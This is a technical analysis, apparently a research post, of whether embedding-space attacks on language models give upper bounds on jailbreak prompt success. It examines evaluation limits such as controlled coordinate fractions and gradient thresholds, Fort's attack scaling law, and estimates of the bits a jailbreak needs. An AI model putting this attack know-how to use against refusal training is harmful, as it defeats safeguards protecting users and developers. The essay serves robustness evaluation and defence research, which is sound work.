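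An embedding search is usually easier than a token search because it has a useful gradient to follow. But a defence may flatten or scramble that gradient without removing the inputs that succeed, which researchers call gradient masking. Masking would lower the embedding attack's success rate, but it wouldn't affect a person trying out stories and cover identities, because they don't use the gradient.

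If a token attack finds a working prompt, an evaluator can easily start the embedding search from that prompt's embeddings and count the starting point as a success. With matching positions and the same judge, the embedding rate is then at least as high as that of any token attack already run. This is a useful check on the search, but it doesn't guarantee anything about prompts nobody has tried.

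### Limits that shut out real tokens

Evaluators often limit how far or in which directions the vectors may move. The bound still holds if every token remains within reach. In the toy example, an attacker who starts at A and can change each coordinate by at most 1 scores at best 0.33, at (1, 1). Token C scores 0.5 but is out of reach, so the bound fails. An attacker who can change only the first coordinate scores at best 0.2, at (2, 0).

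Some limits on the attacker tighten the bound and keep it valid. Suppose the attacker must stay within the triangle with corners A, B and C. All three tokens remain available, so the bound is still valid. The best score in the triangle is 0.67, at (1.5, 1.5), which is closer to the true answer of 0.5 than the unrestricted attack's score of 1. For a real model, the equivalent would be to restrict each vector to weighted averages of the vocabulary's embeddings.

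The limits in published work mostly serve purposes other than covering every token attack. Casper and colleagues clip altered activations to the lowest and highest values in the current batch of examples, to keep attacks in a relevant part of the space. This is sensible for training, but clipping embeddings the same way in an evaluation could exclude any token missing from the batch. Che and colleagues' embedding-space attack changes only the embeddings of one fixed introductory line, and it limits the size of the change. They use it to predict how well prompt attacks will do, so it doesn't need to cover every prompt.

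*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the search altogether by deriving a radius around a prompt's embeddings within which a smoothed version of the model should keep behaving as before. A guarantee of this kind covers every point inside the radius, so it does not depend on gradient descent finding the worst one. However, only a small fraction of token substitutions are small enough to stay inside. The paper calls the analysis heuristic and acknowledges that some attacks shift the embeddings further than the radius.

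Easley and Farquhar set no limit on distance, but they restrict the attacker in two other ways. In some runs, the attacker controls only a share of each embedding's coordinates. The rest stay at the original token's values, which rules out almost every other token. In all runs, the attack ignores gradient coordinates below a small threshold. This excludes no point, but it can keep the search from reaching some.

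### Three meanings of "upper bound"

These conditions let us separate three claims that people word almost identically. One, the *ideal bound*, is that no prompt of a given length can do better than the best possible vectors at the same positions. This is the inequality proved above, so no experiment could refute it.

A *measured bound* is the much stronger claim that no token attack can succeed more often than the embedding-space attack did in a particular experiment. No theorem supports this, and one better prompt attack could refute it. To defend it, an evaluator would have to show that the embedding-space attack covered the relevant prompts, that the same standard of success applied throughout, and that the search came close to the best vectors.

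A *conservative estimate* is a number that has usually been higher than the success rate of prompt attacks on models like the ones tested. This is an empirical regularity, and it can be useful even with exceptions. Schwinn and colleagues made an early claim of this kind when they called embedding-space attacks considerably more powerful than token attacks "at least currently", which leaves room for token attacks to improve.

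Che and colleagues provide the most careful evidence that fine-tuning attacks, which briefly retrain the model, give a conservative estimate of what prompt attacks can do. On 64 of 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also matched or beat an attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the research team had no access to, on 60 of the 65. In a smaller test on jailbreaks, fine-tuning did so on eight of nine models, and the exception was a model trained to comply with everything.

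These are good results, but two details limit what they mean for embedding-space attacks. All 65 models were versions of Llama 3 8B, and 64 of them were successive checkpoints from just eight training methods, so they were far from independent tests. More importantly, the attack that gave the conservative estimates was fine-tuning. Che and colleagues found that embedding-space attacks correlated with prompt attacks in the main experiment, but correlation doesn't make an estimate conservative. An embedding-space attack whose success rate was always ten points below that of prompt attacks would correlate perfectly with them while always underestimating them.

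*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) also uses embedding-space attacks for prediction and does not claim a bound. Its prompt attacker combines six methods, tries 727 prompts on each request, and counts the request as broken if any of them works. One run of an embedding-space attack is not guaranteed to do as well. But it takes about five seconds, while the full set of prompt attacks takes nearly half an hour, so even a rough prediction could save a lot of computing time.

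Easley and Farquhar describe their embedding-space attack as useful for "strictly upper-bounding the attacker's capabilities". The most charitable reading is that "capabilities" means what the attacker can do rather than how often the attacker succeeds. PEZ projects its vectors back to real tokens, and an attacker who is allowed to skip that step has every option a PEZ attacker has, plus many more. When both attacks use the same positions and face no other restrictions, this is the ideal bound, and "strictly" is accurate.

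Their experiment doesn't match that description, because the two attacks use different positions, judges and numbers of tries, and the embedding search ignores small gradients. So the success rates they report are not strict bounds in either the ideal or the measured sense, and are better read as candidates for a conservative estimate. The embedding-space attack succeeded more often than PEZ on every version of Gemma 2 9B they tested, but PEZ is only one token attack, and a fairly weak one. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the attack as "intended to upper bound" what attackers can do, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

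### Why a low rate is more informative than a high one

If token C is deleted from the toy vocabulary, the best remaining prompt scores 0.17 instead of 0.5, but the best vector still scores 1. The supremum over all vectors doesn't depend on which tokens exist, so it doesn't show whether any token lies near a point that works. If the best embedding-space attack succeeds on 98% of requests, the best prompts of the covered length might succeed on anywhere from 0% to 98%, whereas if it succeeds on 2%, they can succeed on at most 2%.

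The bound applies to each request separately, which makes an intermediate success rate easier to interpret. If an embedding attack succeeds on half of the requests, its failure on the rest is some evidence that no prompt of the covered length would work on them either. Only a token attack can show that a real prompt exists for the requests where the embedding attack succeeded. Converting the successful vectors into tokens often fails. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) finds that replacing an attack's vectors with the nearest tokens often changes them too much for the attack to still work.

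An evaluator whose embedding search succeeds knows that the vectors it found work, but learns little about prompts. The evaluator would learn a great deal about prompts from a failed search if it meant that no vectors work, but the search may have missed the ones that do. A low success rate therefore deserves more checking than a high one, with more steps, other starting points and a different optimiser.

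A test of this kind also has to be possible to pass. Evan Hubinger makes this point in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which builds on ideas from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He discusses a more general proposal, in which an adversary describes a situation where a model would behave unacceptably, without having to produce the exact input. Christiano says the adversary should be able to find such situations easily if they exist, and it should still be feasible for a model to behave acceptably in all of them. If the adversary may describe anything, including "an input that would make this model misbehave", no model can pass. Hubinger suggests giving more weight to situations that are more likely to arise in deployment.

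Embedding-space attacks do well on Christiano's first requirement but badly on the second. Easley and Farquhar found that, without their gradient threshold, the attack essentially always succeeded against every defence they tried, including their own. A success rate of 100% is a valid upper bound on what prompts can do, but no rate can exceed 100% anyway, and the bound doesn't distinguish good defences from bad ones. To get rates that differed between defences, they had to weaken the attacker, so the results were no longer guaranteed to be upper bounds.

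## Setting the attacker's strength by the share of embedding dimensions

One of the two limits that Easley and Farquhar put on their attacker is the *controlled fraction* $p$, the share of each embedding's coordinates that the attacker may change. Each of Gemma 2 9B's embeddings has 3,584 coordinates, so the attacker can change all 3,584 at $p = 1$ and 112 at $p = 1/32$, the lowest setting.

Limiting the share of embedding dimensions an attacker controls is an easy way for an evaluator to weaken the attack until some defences survive it. But an attacker who controls even slightly less than the whole embedding cannot produce other prompts, so the proof that the best embedding-space attack bounds every token attack no longer applies. The remaining argument is about how many bits each attacker controls, and it rests mainly on Stanislav Fort's experiments with small models.

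### How the limit works

The evaluator picks a set of coordinates and uses the same set at every position. If the set includes coordinate 7, the attacker can change the seventh number in every embedding of the request. Each update becomes

$$e_{i,k} \leftarrow e_{i,k} - m_k\,u_{i,k}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{d} m_k = p\,d$$

where $e_{i,k}$ is coordinate $k$ of the embedding at position $i$, $u_{i,k}$ is the step that the unrestricted attack would take there, and $d$ is the number of coordinates. The mask $m_k$ is 1 for coordinates in the set and 0 for the rest, which keep the original token's values throughout.

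The attacker's strength depends on the length of the request as well as the controlled fraction, because the attacker can change more numbers in a longer request. It may also depend on which coordinates the attacker controls. Every position shares the same set, so a set that includes coordinates with a large effect on the output helps the attacker at every position in the request.

### Why not limit the distance instead?

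Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that this restriction looks a bit strange and that a geometric limit is the obvious alternative. They decided against one after comparing the vectors from successful, unrestricted attacks with the original embeddings. The ratio of their lengths was very close to 1, and so was their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

An attack can change every coordinate of an embedding and still barely affect its length or its cosine similarity to the original. Suppose the coordinates have a typical size of 1, and the attack adds or subtracts 0.1 from each in a pattern unrelated to the original values. The vector gets about 0.5% longer, and its cosine similarity to the original is about 0.995. An evaluator who required a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 would still allow this attack.

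That is a good reason not to set the attacker's strength by length or angle, but a weaker reason to reject every distance limit. In the example, the attack moves the vector by a tenth of its length, but an evaluator could cap the move at a twentieth or a hundredth. Ciosek and colleagues used such caps.

Easley and Farquhar also doubt that distance inside a model is a good guide to behaviour. They trained models with hidden backdoors and found that very different behaviours could have internal representations with a cosine similarity above 0.99, while identical harmful replies in different contexts could have a similarity near 0 or −1. But they had added training terms that pushed some of these representations together or apart, to make the backdoors harder to remove. The result therefore shows that distance can mislead, but not how often it does so for input embeddings in ordinary models.

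The two kinds of limit are also less separate than they look. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, studied attacks on image classifiers that could change only a random subset of the input's numbers. Their results match a very simple model, in which the classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights $w_k$. If the attacker can change each controlled coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$, the best attack moves every one of them by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that helps. The score then changes by

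$$\varepsilon \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{controlled}} |w_k| \;\approx\; \varepsilon\, p \sum_{k=1}^{d} |w_k|$$

for a random set of coordinates. Halving $p$ therefore has the same effect as halving $\varepsilon$. If the limit applies to the length of the whole change instead, the same reasoning gives $\varepsilon\sqrt{p}$. When Godfrey and colleagues plotted success rates against these combined quantities, the curves for different values of $p$ nearly coincided. On a standard classifier, success fell substantially only once the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the input.

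By this rule, an attacker with $p = 1/32$ has to move each controlled coordinate 32 times as far to be as strong as one with full control. Easley and Farquhar set no distance limit, so their attacker can do that if 500 steps are enough. If language models were linear, the controlled fraction would hardly restrict an attacker with enough steps. Where success falls as $p$ shrinks, either the model isn't linear over such distances or the search doesn't get far enough.

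With some standard step sizes, Godfrey and colleagues found that their attack never used the full distance it was allowed, so they adjusted the step size to the number of controlled coordinates. An evaluator who uses the same learning rate for every value of $p$ could conclude that a model is robust when the search was too slow. They also note that carefully chosen subspaces would probably allow more successful attacks than random ones. A test with a single random set of coordinates may therefore understate what an attacker could do with the best set of the same size.

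### Fort's scaling law

Easley and Farquhar suggest thinking of their limits on the attacker in terms of information. An attacker who controls fewer coordinates, or controls each one more coarsely, has fewer effective bits to work with. They cite *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* for this idea. The published version of the theory and experiments is Fort (2025), *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*.

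It is an old puzzle why image classifiers are so easy to fool. A small colour image might consist of 3,072 numbers, while the classifier chooses between only ten labels. Fort suspects that this mismatch makes attacks possible, because the attacker has far more control over the input than it takes to pick an output. Language models are convenient for testing this because the experimenter can make the number of possible outputs as large as they like by using longer replies, since a vocabulary of $V$ tokens gives $V^t$ possible replies of $t$ tokens.

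Suppose the attacker controls a fraction $p$ of the coordinates in $a$ embeddings, and the computer stores each coordinate with $b$ bits. (Fort calls the fraction $f$ and uses $p$ for the bits.)

1. The attacker controls $p\,a\,d\,b$ bits of input.
2. Specifying a reply of $t$ tokens takes $t \log_2 V$ bits.
3. Assume that it takes $\chi$ bits of input to fix one bit of output. The longest reply the attacker can dictate, $t_{\max}$, then satisfies $\chi\, t_{\max} \log_2 V = p\,a\,d\,b$.
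4. Solving for $t_{\max}$ gives

$$t_{\max} = \kappa\, p\, a, \qquad \kappa = \frac{d\,b}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

The *attack multiplier* $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate by controlling one whole embedding. The *attack resistance* $\chi$ is higher for models that are harder to control. If the same perturbation has to work on $n$ different prompts, with a different target for each, the attacker has to dictate $n$ times as much output, so $t_{\max}$ falls to $\kappa p a / n$.

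Steps 1 and 2 are just counting, and step 3 is the hypothesis. Counting shows that $\chi$ must be at least 1 if the attacker wants to be able to dictate any reply. Ten bits can distinguish only 1,024 inputs, and each input leads to one reply if the model always picks its most probable token, so ten bits of input can't select among more than 1,024 replies. Counting doesn't explain why $\chi$ should be the same for different models, or even for different attacks on one model, so that has to be tested by experiment.

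### What the experiments found

Fort attacked eight small models. Five came from Pythia, a series built for research, two were Phi models from Microsoft, and one was a tiny model trained on children's stories. For each run he drew one random sequence of tokens as the prompt and another as the target, so the target was nonsense that the model was unlikely to produce otherwise. He then adjusted the embeddings at the first $a$ positions for 300 steps with the Adam optimiser, and repeated this for targets ranging from one token to over 1,000.

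The score for a run was the share of target tokens that the model ranked first, given the correct target tokens before them. This score falls as the target gets longer, and $t_{\max}$ is the length at which a curve fitted to the scores crosses 50%. This is a looser standard than "dictating" a reply suggests, because at $t_{\max}$ the model gets only about half of the tokens right and would soon diverge from the target if it generated the reply on its own.

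| Model | Coordinates per embedding ($d$) | Attack multiplier ($\kappa$) | Attack resistance ($\chi$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

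For each model, $t_{\max}$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of embeddings under attack. On Pythia-1.4B, it rose from 124 tokens with one embedding to 910 with eight. The attack resistance varies more across models. Fort calls it remarkably stable, at about 16 to 25, which is fair for the Pythia models, given that the largest has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. But Phi-1's attack resistance is 49, almost twice that of Phi-1.5, which has the same size and the same number of coordinates, so training evidently matters as well.

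The test most relevant to Easley and Farquhar's limit used Pythia-1.4B. Fort let the attacker change a random half, quarter or eighth of the coordinates in one embedding. According to the law, controlling half of one embedding should be as effective as controlling a whole embedding that has to work on two prompts at once, and the results for all these set-ups fell close to one line. In another demonstration, changing 25 of the 1,024 coordinates in the first token's embedding, less than 1/32 of them, made a model complete "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =" with "turtle". Changing all 1,024 made the model recite 40 tokens of poetry.

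These results support treating $p$ as a measure of the attacker's strength only in combination with length, because $p$ and $a$ enter the law as a product. By Fort's law, a thirty-token request at $p = 1/32$ gives the attacker as much control as a ten-token request at about $p = 1/11$. To keep attackers equally strong on every request, an evaluator would have to lower $p$ for the longer ones.

### Comparing embeddings with tokens

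To test whether a bit of input controls as much output in a token attack as in an embedding attack, Fort also ran a token attack on Pythia-70M. The attack replaced the first $a$ tokens of a 40-token prompt, one position at a time, trying all 50,304 vocabulary entries at each position and keeping the best. Forcing one chosen output token took about 12 input tokens, forcing two took about 17, and forcing four took about 33. On average, one input token controlled about 0.12 output tokens, compared with 24.2 for one embedding.

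If only the number of bits mattered, the ratio between these multipliers would be

$$\frac{\kappa_{\text{token}}}{\kappa} = \frac{\log_2 V}{d\,b} = \frac{15.6}{512 \times 16} \approx 2 \times 10^{-3}$$

The measured ratio was about $5 \times 10^{-3}$. Fort reasonably counts this as a success for such a simple theory, given how much the two attacks differ. Per bit, though, the tokens were 2.6 times as effective, with an attack resistance of 8.3, compared with 21.7 for embeddings. Fort attributes this difference to training, in which the model learned to respond to tokens but never saw arbitrary vectors.

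The true gap may be larger, because choosing tokens one at a time can miss combinations that work better together, and the best token attack might need fewer tokens than this search did. The embedding search may also have missed better attacks, which would make the gap smaller. The comparison comes from a single model with 70 million parameters and targets of at most four tokens, so 2.6 is a very rough exchange rate.

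### The bit count for Gemma

An attacker at $p = 1/32$ controls 112 coordinates at each position, which hold 112 × 16 = 1,792 bits at 16 bits per number. Picking one token from Gemma's vocabulary of 256,128 takes $\log_2 256{,}128 \approx 18$ bits. So even the weakest attacker in Easley and Farquhar's test nominally controls about 100 times as many bits per position as someone typing a prompt.

Far fewer of those bits are usable. In the format Fort used, a coordinate can distinguish 0.1000 from 0.1001, but the layers respond so smoothly that the difference barely affects the output. Many coordinates may also have overlapping effects, so that setting one adds little once another is set. And gradient descent can't choose bit patterns freely, because it moves the vector step by step from its starting point.

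Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much information one vector can carry. They placed a single adjustable vector before a text, froze the model, and trained the vector until the model could reproduce the text with more than 99% of tokens correct. With Llama 3.1 8B, this worked for book passages of up to 1,568 tokens and for strings of random words of up to 792 tokens. For the random words, the vector reduced the model's uncertainty by only about 4,500 bits, or roughly one bit per coordinate, although it nominally holds 65,536 bits.

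This ratio is close to the lower end of Fort's range for Pythia, although the method, model family and measure of success all differed. Kuratov and colleagues also found that capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as Fort's law predicts. With 16 vectors, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, slightly less than 16 times as many as with one. So Fort's results seem to hold broadly for models close to Gemma's size.

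The same experiments, however, show that a nominal bit count is an unreliable guide to how much text an embedding can hold. Five models with between 1 and 1.4 billion parameters all had 2,048 coordinates per embedding, but the number of tokens a single vector could hold ranged from 128 to 512. Pythia-2.8B has more coordinates than any of them, yet its vectors could hold only 128 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues attribute part of this variation to better training in newer models.

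The nominal bit count overstates an attacker's strength only for embeddings, so a comparison between attackers should discount embedding bits but not token bits. If Fort's factor of 2.6 applied to Gemma, each coordinate would be worth about 6 bits of token choice instead of 16, and the 112 coordinates would be worth nearly 700 bits. That is still almost 40 times as many bits as one token provides.

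PEZ's 60 extra tokens amount to about 1,080 bits. At $p = 1/32$, the embedding-space attack on a ten-token request controls 17,920 nominal bits, or about 6,900 after the discount. By this measure, the embedding attacker is still more than six times as strong as the PEZ attacker.

### Almost no other prompt is within reach

However, having more bits does not give the embedding attacker access to the same inputs. At $p = 1/32$, the attacker can turn one token's embedding into another's only if the two already agree on all 3,472 coordinates that can't change, which hardly ever happens. Easley and Farquhar sampled differences between individual coordinates of Gemma's token embeddings, and about 99% were larger than 0.025.

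Raising $p$ doesn't solve the problem until $p$ reaches 1. Suppose an attacker controls 99% of the coordinates, which leaves 36 fixed. We can generously count any difference below 0.025 as a match. If the coordinates were independent, the chance that a given token matched on all 36 would be $0.01^{36}$, or $10^{-72}$. Even with 256,128 tokens, the chance of finding a match would be about $10^{-67}$. Real coordinates aren't independent, and a few vocabulary entries that never came up in training might have nearly identical embeddings. But for practical purposes, the only prompt the attacker can produce is the original request.

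The proof that covered every ten-token prompt at $p = 1$ therefore covers only one prompt at any lower setting, so nearly all of the coverage is lost as soon as $p$ drops below 1, rather than gradually as it falls to 1/32. The proof still guarantees that the best restricted attack does at least as well as simply asking, but that doesn't bound what jailbreak prompts can do.

If each larger set of coordinates contains the smaller ones, an attacker with a higher $p$ can do everything that an attacker with a lower $p$ can. The best possible success rate therefore can't fall as $p$ rises, so the rate at $p = 1/8$ may underestimate the rate at $p = 1$. Suppose the best attack succeeds on 20% of requests at $p = 1/8$. The best attack at $p = 1$ might succeed on 90%, and the best prompts might succeed on anything up to 90%, so the 20% is not an upper bound for prompts.

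High attack success rates at low $p$ are easier to use. If a defence fails at $p = 1/32$, it would fail at least as often against the best attack with full control. Limiting $p$ is therefore useful for comparing defences. In Easley and Farquhar's most convincing comparison, their own defence stopped more attacks at $p = 1$ than the alternatives did at $p = 1/32$. This shows that their defence is much harder to break through the embeddings, whether or not the result carries over to prompts.

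### From random targets to jailbreaks

Fort's attacker has to force an exact sequence of random tokens. A jailbreaker has an easier job, because a compliant reply is ordinary English and many different replies would do. Kuratov and colleagues found that the limit on how much text a vector can encode depends on how hard the text is for the model to predict, not on its length. One vector could therefore hold about twice as many tokens of a book as of random words, while reducing the model's uncertainty by a similar amount.

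We can use this to estimate how many bits a jailbreak takes. If a model starts with a loss of 2, or about 2.9 bits per token, on a 16-token harmful opening, an attacker must supply about 46 bits to make the opening near-certain. At an attack resistance of 20, which is typical for Pythia, that takes 920 nominal bits. A single embedding at $p = 1/32$ has 1,792. An attacker who controls 112 coordinates in each of ten embeddings could supply about 900 bits of output, nearly twenty times what the jailbreak requires.

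On an undefended model, then, the lowest setting in Easley and Farquhar's test should hardly restrict the attacker. But prompts also seem to give the attacker enough control. With Fort's attack resistance of 8.3 for tokens, PEZ's 60 tokens could supply about 130 bits, well over the 46 needed. When both attackers have more than enough control, comparing their totals doesn't help much in predicting which will succeed more often. The comparison would matter for a model that required, say, 300 bits, which the embeddings could supply but the 60 tokens could not. A good defence might raise the requirement that far by making harmful openings much less likely before any attack.

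A defence might also change the attack resistance, though not necessarily by the same amount for embedding and token attacks. Fort expects adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it, to have some effect on attack resistance, but did not test this. None of the models in his experiments had received the safety training that teaches a chatbot to refuse. If a defence made the model ignore odd vectors but left it vulnerable to a clever cover story, attack resistance would rise for embeddings but not for tokens, and the embedding attacker's advantage in bits could disappear.

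Model size is probably a smaller worry. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) studied several model families and attacks on classification tasks, and found that without explicit safety training, larger models are not consistently more robust. This fits the lack of a clear trend in Fort's figures for Pythia. But it also means that results for small models not trained to refuse carry over best to large models that also lack this training, and an evaluator testing a defence is working with a different kind of model.

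An evaluator could check this by repeating Fort's experiments on the defended model, using harmless random targets and both embedding and prompt attacks. If the attack resistance were about the same as before the defence, the bit-counting argument would at least use figures that apply to the defended model. If it had risen sharply only for embedding attacks, a low success rate at $p = 1/32$ would be poor evidence about prompts.

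## The minimum step size and the distance between tokens

Easley and Farquhar also limit their attacker with a threshold on the gradient. Before each update, their code sets every gradient coordinate smaller than the threshold to zero, so that step's gradient doesn't move the embedding along those coordinates. The threshold is 2×10⁻⁶ for Gemma 2 9B and 1×10⁻⁵ for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. They report that without it, embedding-space attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods", including their own. With it, their strongest defence for Gemma 2 9B stopped about half of the attacks, even when the attacker controlled every coordinate.

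Every difference they report between defences under this attack therefore depends on the threshold. The threshold applies to the gradient, although they describe it as a minimum step size, far smaller than the distances between tokens. A model could do well on this test just because its gradients are small.

### What the threshold is meant to do

With $g_k$ for the gradient at coordinate $k$ and $\tau$ for the threshold, the optimiser receives

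$$\tilde g_k = \begin{cases} g_k & \text{if } |g_k| \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Like limiting the controlled fraction, setting a minimum step size is meant to leave the attacker fewer usable bits. If a coordinate can range from −4 to 4, steps of 0.001 give it about 8,000 possible values, or 13 bits, while steps of 0.025 give it about 320, or a little over 8 bits.

Something like a minimum step size seems necessary, because an unrestricted attack can exploit changes to the embeddings far smaller than any change of wording would make. Such an attack may not even need a gradient. Dubey and colleagues succeeded on every request with a search that only added random noise to the embeddings, repeatedly, with a typical size between 0.003 and 0.08 per coordinate depending on the model.

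The test would be of little use for studying prompts if the attacker could no longer make changes as large as a switch from one token to another. To show that it can, Easley and Farquhar compare the threshold with the first percentile of their sampled coordinate differences between tokens, 2.5×10⁻². The threshold for the 9B model is 12,500 times smaller than that. If both numbers were distances, the attacker could reproduce almost any difference between two tokens very precisely.

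However, the threshold doesn't restrict a coordinate to a grid of allowed values. A coordinate can move up by 0.0500001 in one step and down by 0.05 in the next, for a net change of 0.0000001. An evaluator could impose a grid by rounding every coordinate to the nearest multiple of 0.025 before running the model. The attacker would then have a known number of bits, and every token's embedding would lie within half a grid step of an allowed point in each coordinate.

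### A slope is not a distance

The gradient measures how much the loss changes per unit of movement, whereas the gap between two tokens is an amount of movement. To compare them, an evaluator has to know how the optimiser turns one into the other. In plain gradient descent, each step is the gradient times the learning rate, which is 0.2 in this attack, and the attack runs for 500 steps:

| Constant gradient | Movement per step | Movement in 500 steps |
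|---|---|---|
| 2×10⁻⁶ (threshold for 9B) | 4×10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁴ |
| 1×10⁻⁵ (threshold for 2B) | 2×10⁻⁶ | 1×10⁻³ |
| 2.5×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁵ | 2.5×10⁻² |

Over the whole run, a coordinate right at the 9B threshold would cover less than 1% of the first-percentile gap. To cross that gap, it would need an average gradient 125 times as large as the threshold. So if the attack used plain gradient descent, many coordinates could pass the threshold without ever moving as far as the gap between tokens.

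But plain gradient descent would also make the threshold almost irrelevant. Moving a coordinate by $0.2\,g$ against its slope lowers the loss by about $0.2\,g^2$. A ten-token request has 35,840 coordinates, and even if all of them had gradients just below the threshold, the most they could contribute over the run is about

$$500 \times 35{,}840 \times 0.2 \times (2\times10^{-6})^2 \approx 1.4\times10^{-5}$$

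Discarding this contribution should make no visible difference to a loss that might start at 2. (This is a first-order estimate. Small moves could in principle reach a steeper region, but a coordinate whose gradient grew past the threshold would start moving anyway.) Yet Easley and Farquhar found that the threshold separates near-certain success from frequent failure. The most likely explanation is that their optimiser does not take tiny steps when gradients are tiny.

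### What an adaptive optimiser changes

According to their appendix, "all methods on all tasks" use an optimiser called Adafactor. That sentence introduces the training settings for the defences, and they do not name the attack's optimiser separately. The attack's use of Adafactor is therefore an inference, though the calculation above makes it a fairly safe one.

As *Adafactor* (2018) describes it, the optimiser divides each gradient by its own recent size and makes the step proportional to the size of the numbers it is adjusting. Leaving out some refinements, the update is

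$$e_k \leftarrow e_k - \eta \cdot \mathrm{RMS}(e) \cdot \frac{g_k}{\sqrt{v_k}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mathrm{RMS}(e)$ is the root-mean-square size of the adjustable numbers, and $v_k$ is a running average of the squared gradient at coordinate $k$. Optax, the software library that Easley and Farquhar used, includes the $\mathrm{RMS}(e)$ factor by default. It also keeps a separate $v_k$ for every coordinate unless the block of numbers is at least 128 wide in two dimensions, which a single short request is not.

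On the first step, $v_k$ is $g_k^2$, so the fraction is +1 or −1. A coordinate with a gradient of 2.1×10⁻⁶ moves the same distance as one with a gradient of 0.1, while a coordinate with a gradient of 1.9×10⁻⁶ doesn't move at all. At a learning rate of 0.2, the distance is a fifth of the typical size of the embedding's coordinates. (If the code adjusts an offset that starts at zero, the first steps are much smaller, but they still don't depend on the size of the gradient.) With this optimiser, the threshold mainly controls which coordinates move and has little effect on how finely they move.

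Thresholding the gradient can even make some moves larger. If a coordinate's gradient stays below the threshold for 99 steps, the running average of its squared gradients is zero. When the gradient exceeds the threshold at step 100, Adafactor's recommended settings give its square a weight of only $100^{-0.8}$, or about 0.025, in the average. The gradient divided by the square root of that average is then about 6.3 instead of 1. Adafactor scales the whole update down if its root-mean-square size exceeds 1, but that wouldn't happen if only a few coordinates jumped at once.

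Gradient clipping limits the overall length of the gradient. *Adafactor* points out that this also limits the length of each step in plain gradient descent, but not in an adaptive method, because the optimiser rescales the gradient afterwards. For the same reason, a minimum gradient doesn't set a minimum step in an adaptive method. Learning rates don't carry over between the two kinds of optimiser either. In the paper's translation experiments, plain gradient descent did best at a learning rate 2,000 times as high as that of Adam, an adaptive optimiser, and still did slightly worse than Adam.

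### How far apart two tokens are

Even a genuine minimum step would have to be compared with the right measure of distance between tokens, and there are several. Suppose two tokens have the four-dimensional embeddings (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0.02, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2). The smallest coordinate difference is 0.02, the largest is 1.2, and the straight-line distance between the vectors is about 1.58. An attacker who starts at the first token and can move each coordinate by up to 0.025 can match the second token's first coordinate, but will still be far from the token itself. To reach it, the attacker must be able to move a coordinate by 1.2.

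The distance also depends on which two tokens are compared. A random pair will usually be much further apart than a token and its nearest neighbour, which might be a different spelling of the same word.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured distance in a way that better shows whether an attacker can reach another token. For each of the 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, they found the nearest other token, measuring distance as the largest difference in any coordinate. The closest pair was 0.030 apart. Across all tokens, the distance to the nearest other token had a tenth percentile of 0.072, a median of 0.106 and a ninetieth percentile of 0.134. Their experiments allowed changes of 0.001 to 0.002 per coordinate, which is at most 7% of the way to any other token. They say that such changes do not represent word substitutions.

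An attacker who can move every coordinate of a BERT-tiny embedding by 0.030 can turn at least one token into another. Easley and Farquhar's figure for Gemma is similar, at 0.025, but moving every coordinate of a Gemma embedding by that much can match a typical token in only about one coordinate in a hundred.

The first percentile is far smaller than a typical difference between tokens, as a rough calculation shows. If the differences between random tokens follow a normal distribution around zero, a first percentile of 0.025 in absolute value implies a standard deviation of about 2. The median would then be about 1.3, and the largest of the 3,584 differences between two random tokens would usually be more than 7. Real embeddings won't follow this distribution exactly, and nearest neighbours will be closer. But a typical coordinate would have to move about fifty times 0.025 to match another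 token. Under plain gradient descent, moving a coordinate by 7 in 500 steps takes an average gradient of 0.07, which is 35,000 times the threshold.

Measurements also depend on where in the model the evaluator takes them. Like the original transformer, Gemma multiplies each embedding by the square root of its number of coordinates before the first layer. For Gemma 2 9B, the factor is about 60, so a difference of 0.025 in the embedding table becomes 1.5 after scaling. A standard deviation of 2 would be surprisingly large for entries in the table, which suggests that Easley and Farquhar measured after scaling.

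Switching from scaled to unscaled embeddings shrinks distances by a factor of 60 and increases gradients by the same factor, even though the model is the same. This happens because moving an entry in the embedding table by 0.001 moves the first layer's input by 0.06. A coordinate could therefore fail a threshold of 2×10⁻⁶ in one version of the code and pass it easily in the other. Adafactor's steps largely adapt to the change because they are proportional to the size of the embeddings, but the threshold is applied to the gradient before Adafactor computes its step.

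### How rescaling changes the result

The same problem arises if the evaluator rescales the loss. Multiplying the loss by a constant $c$ doesn't change which inputs are best for the attacker, but it multiplies every gradient by $c$, so a coordinate now survives if

$$|g_k| \ge \frac{\tau}{c}$$

where $g_k$ is the original gradient. An attack that sums the loss over 16 target tokens, for instance, has gradients 16 times as large as one that averages it. Keeping the threshold at 2×10⁻⁶ and switching from the average to the sum would be equivalent to lowering the threshold to 1.25×10⁻⁷. The attacker would get stronger because of a bookkeeping choice.

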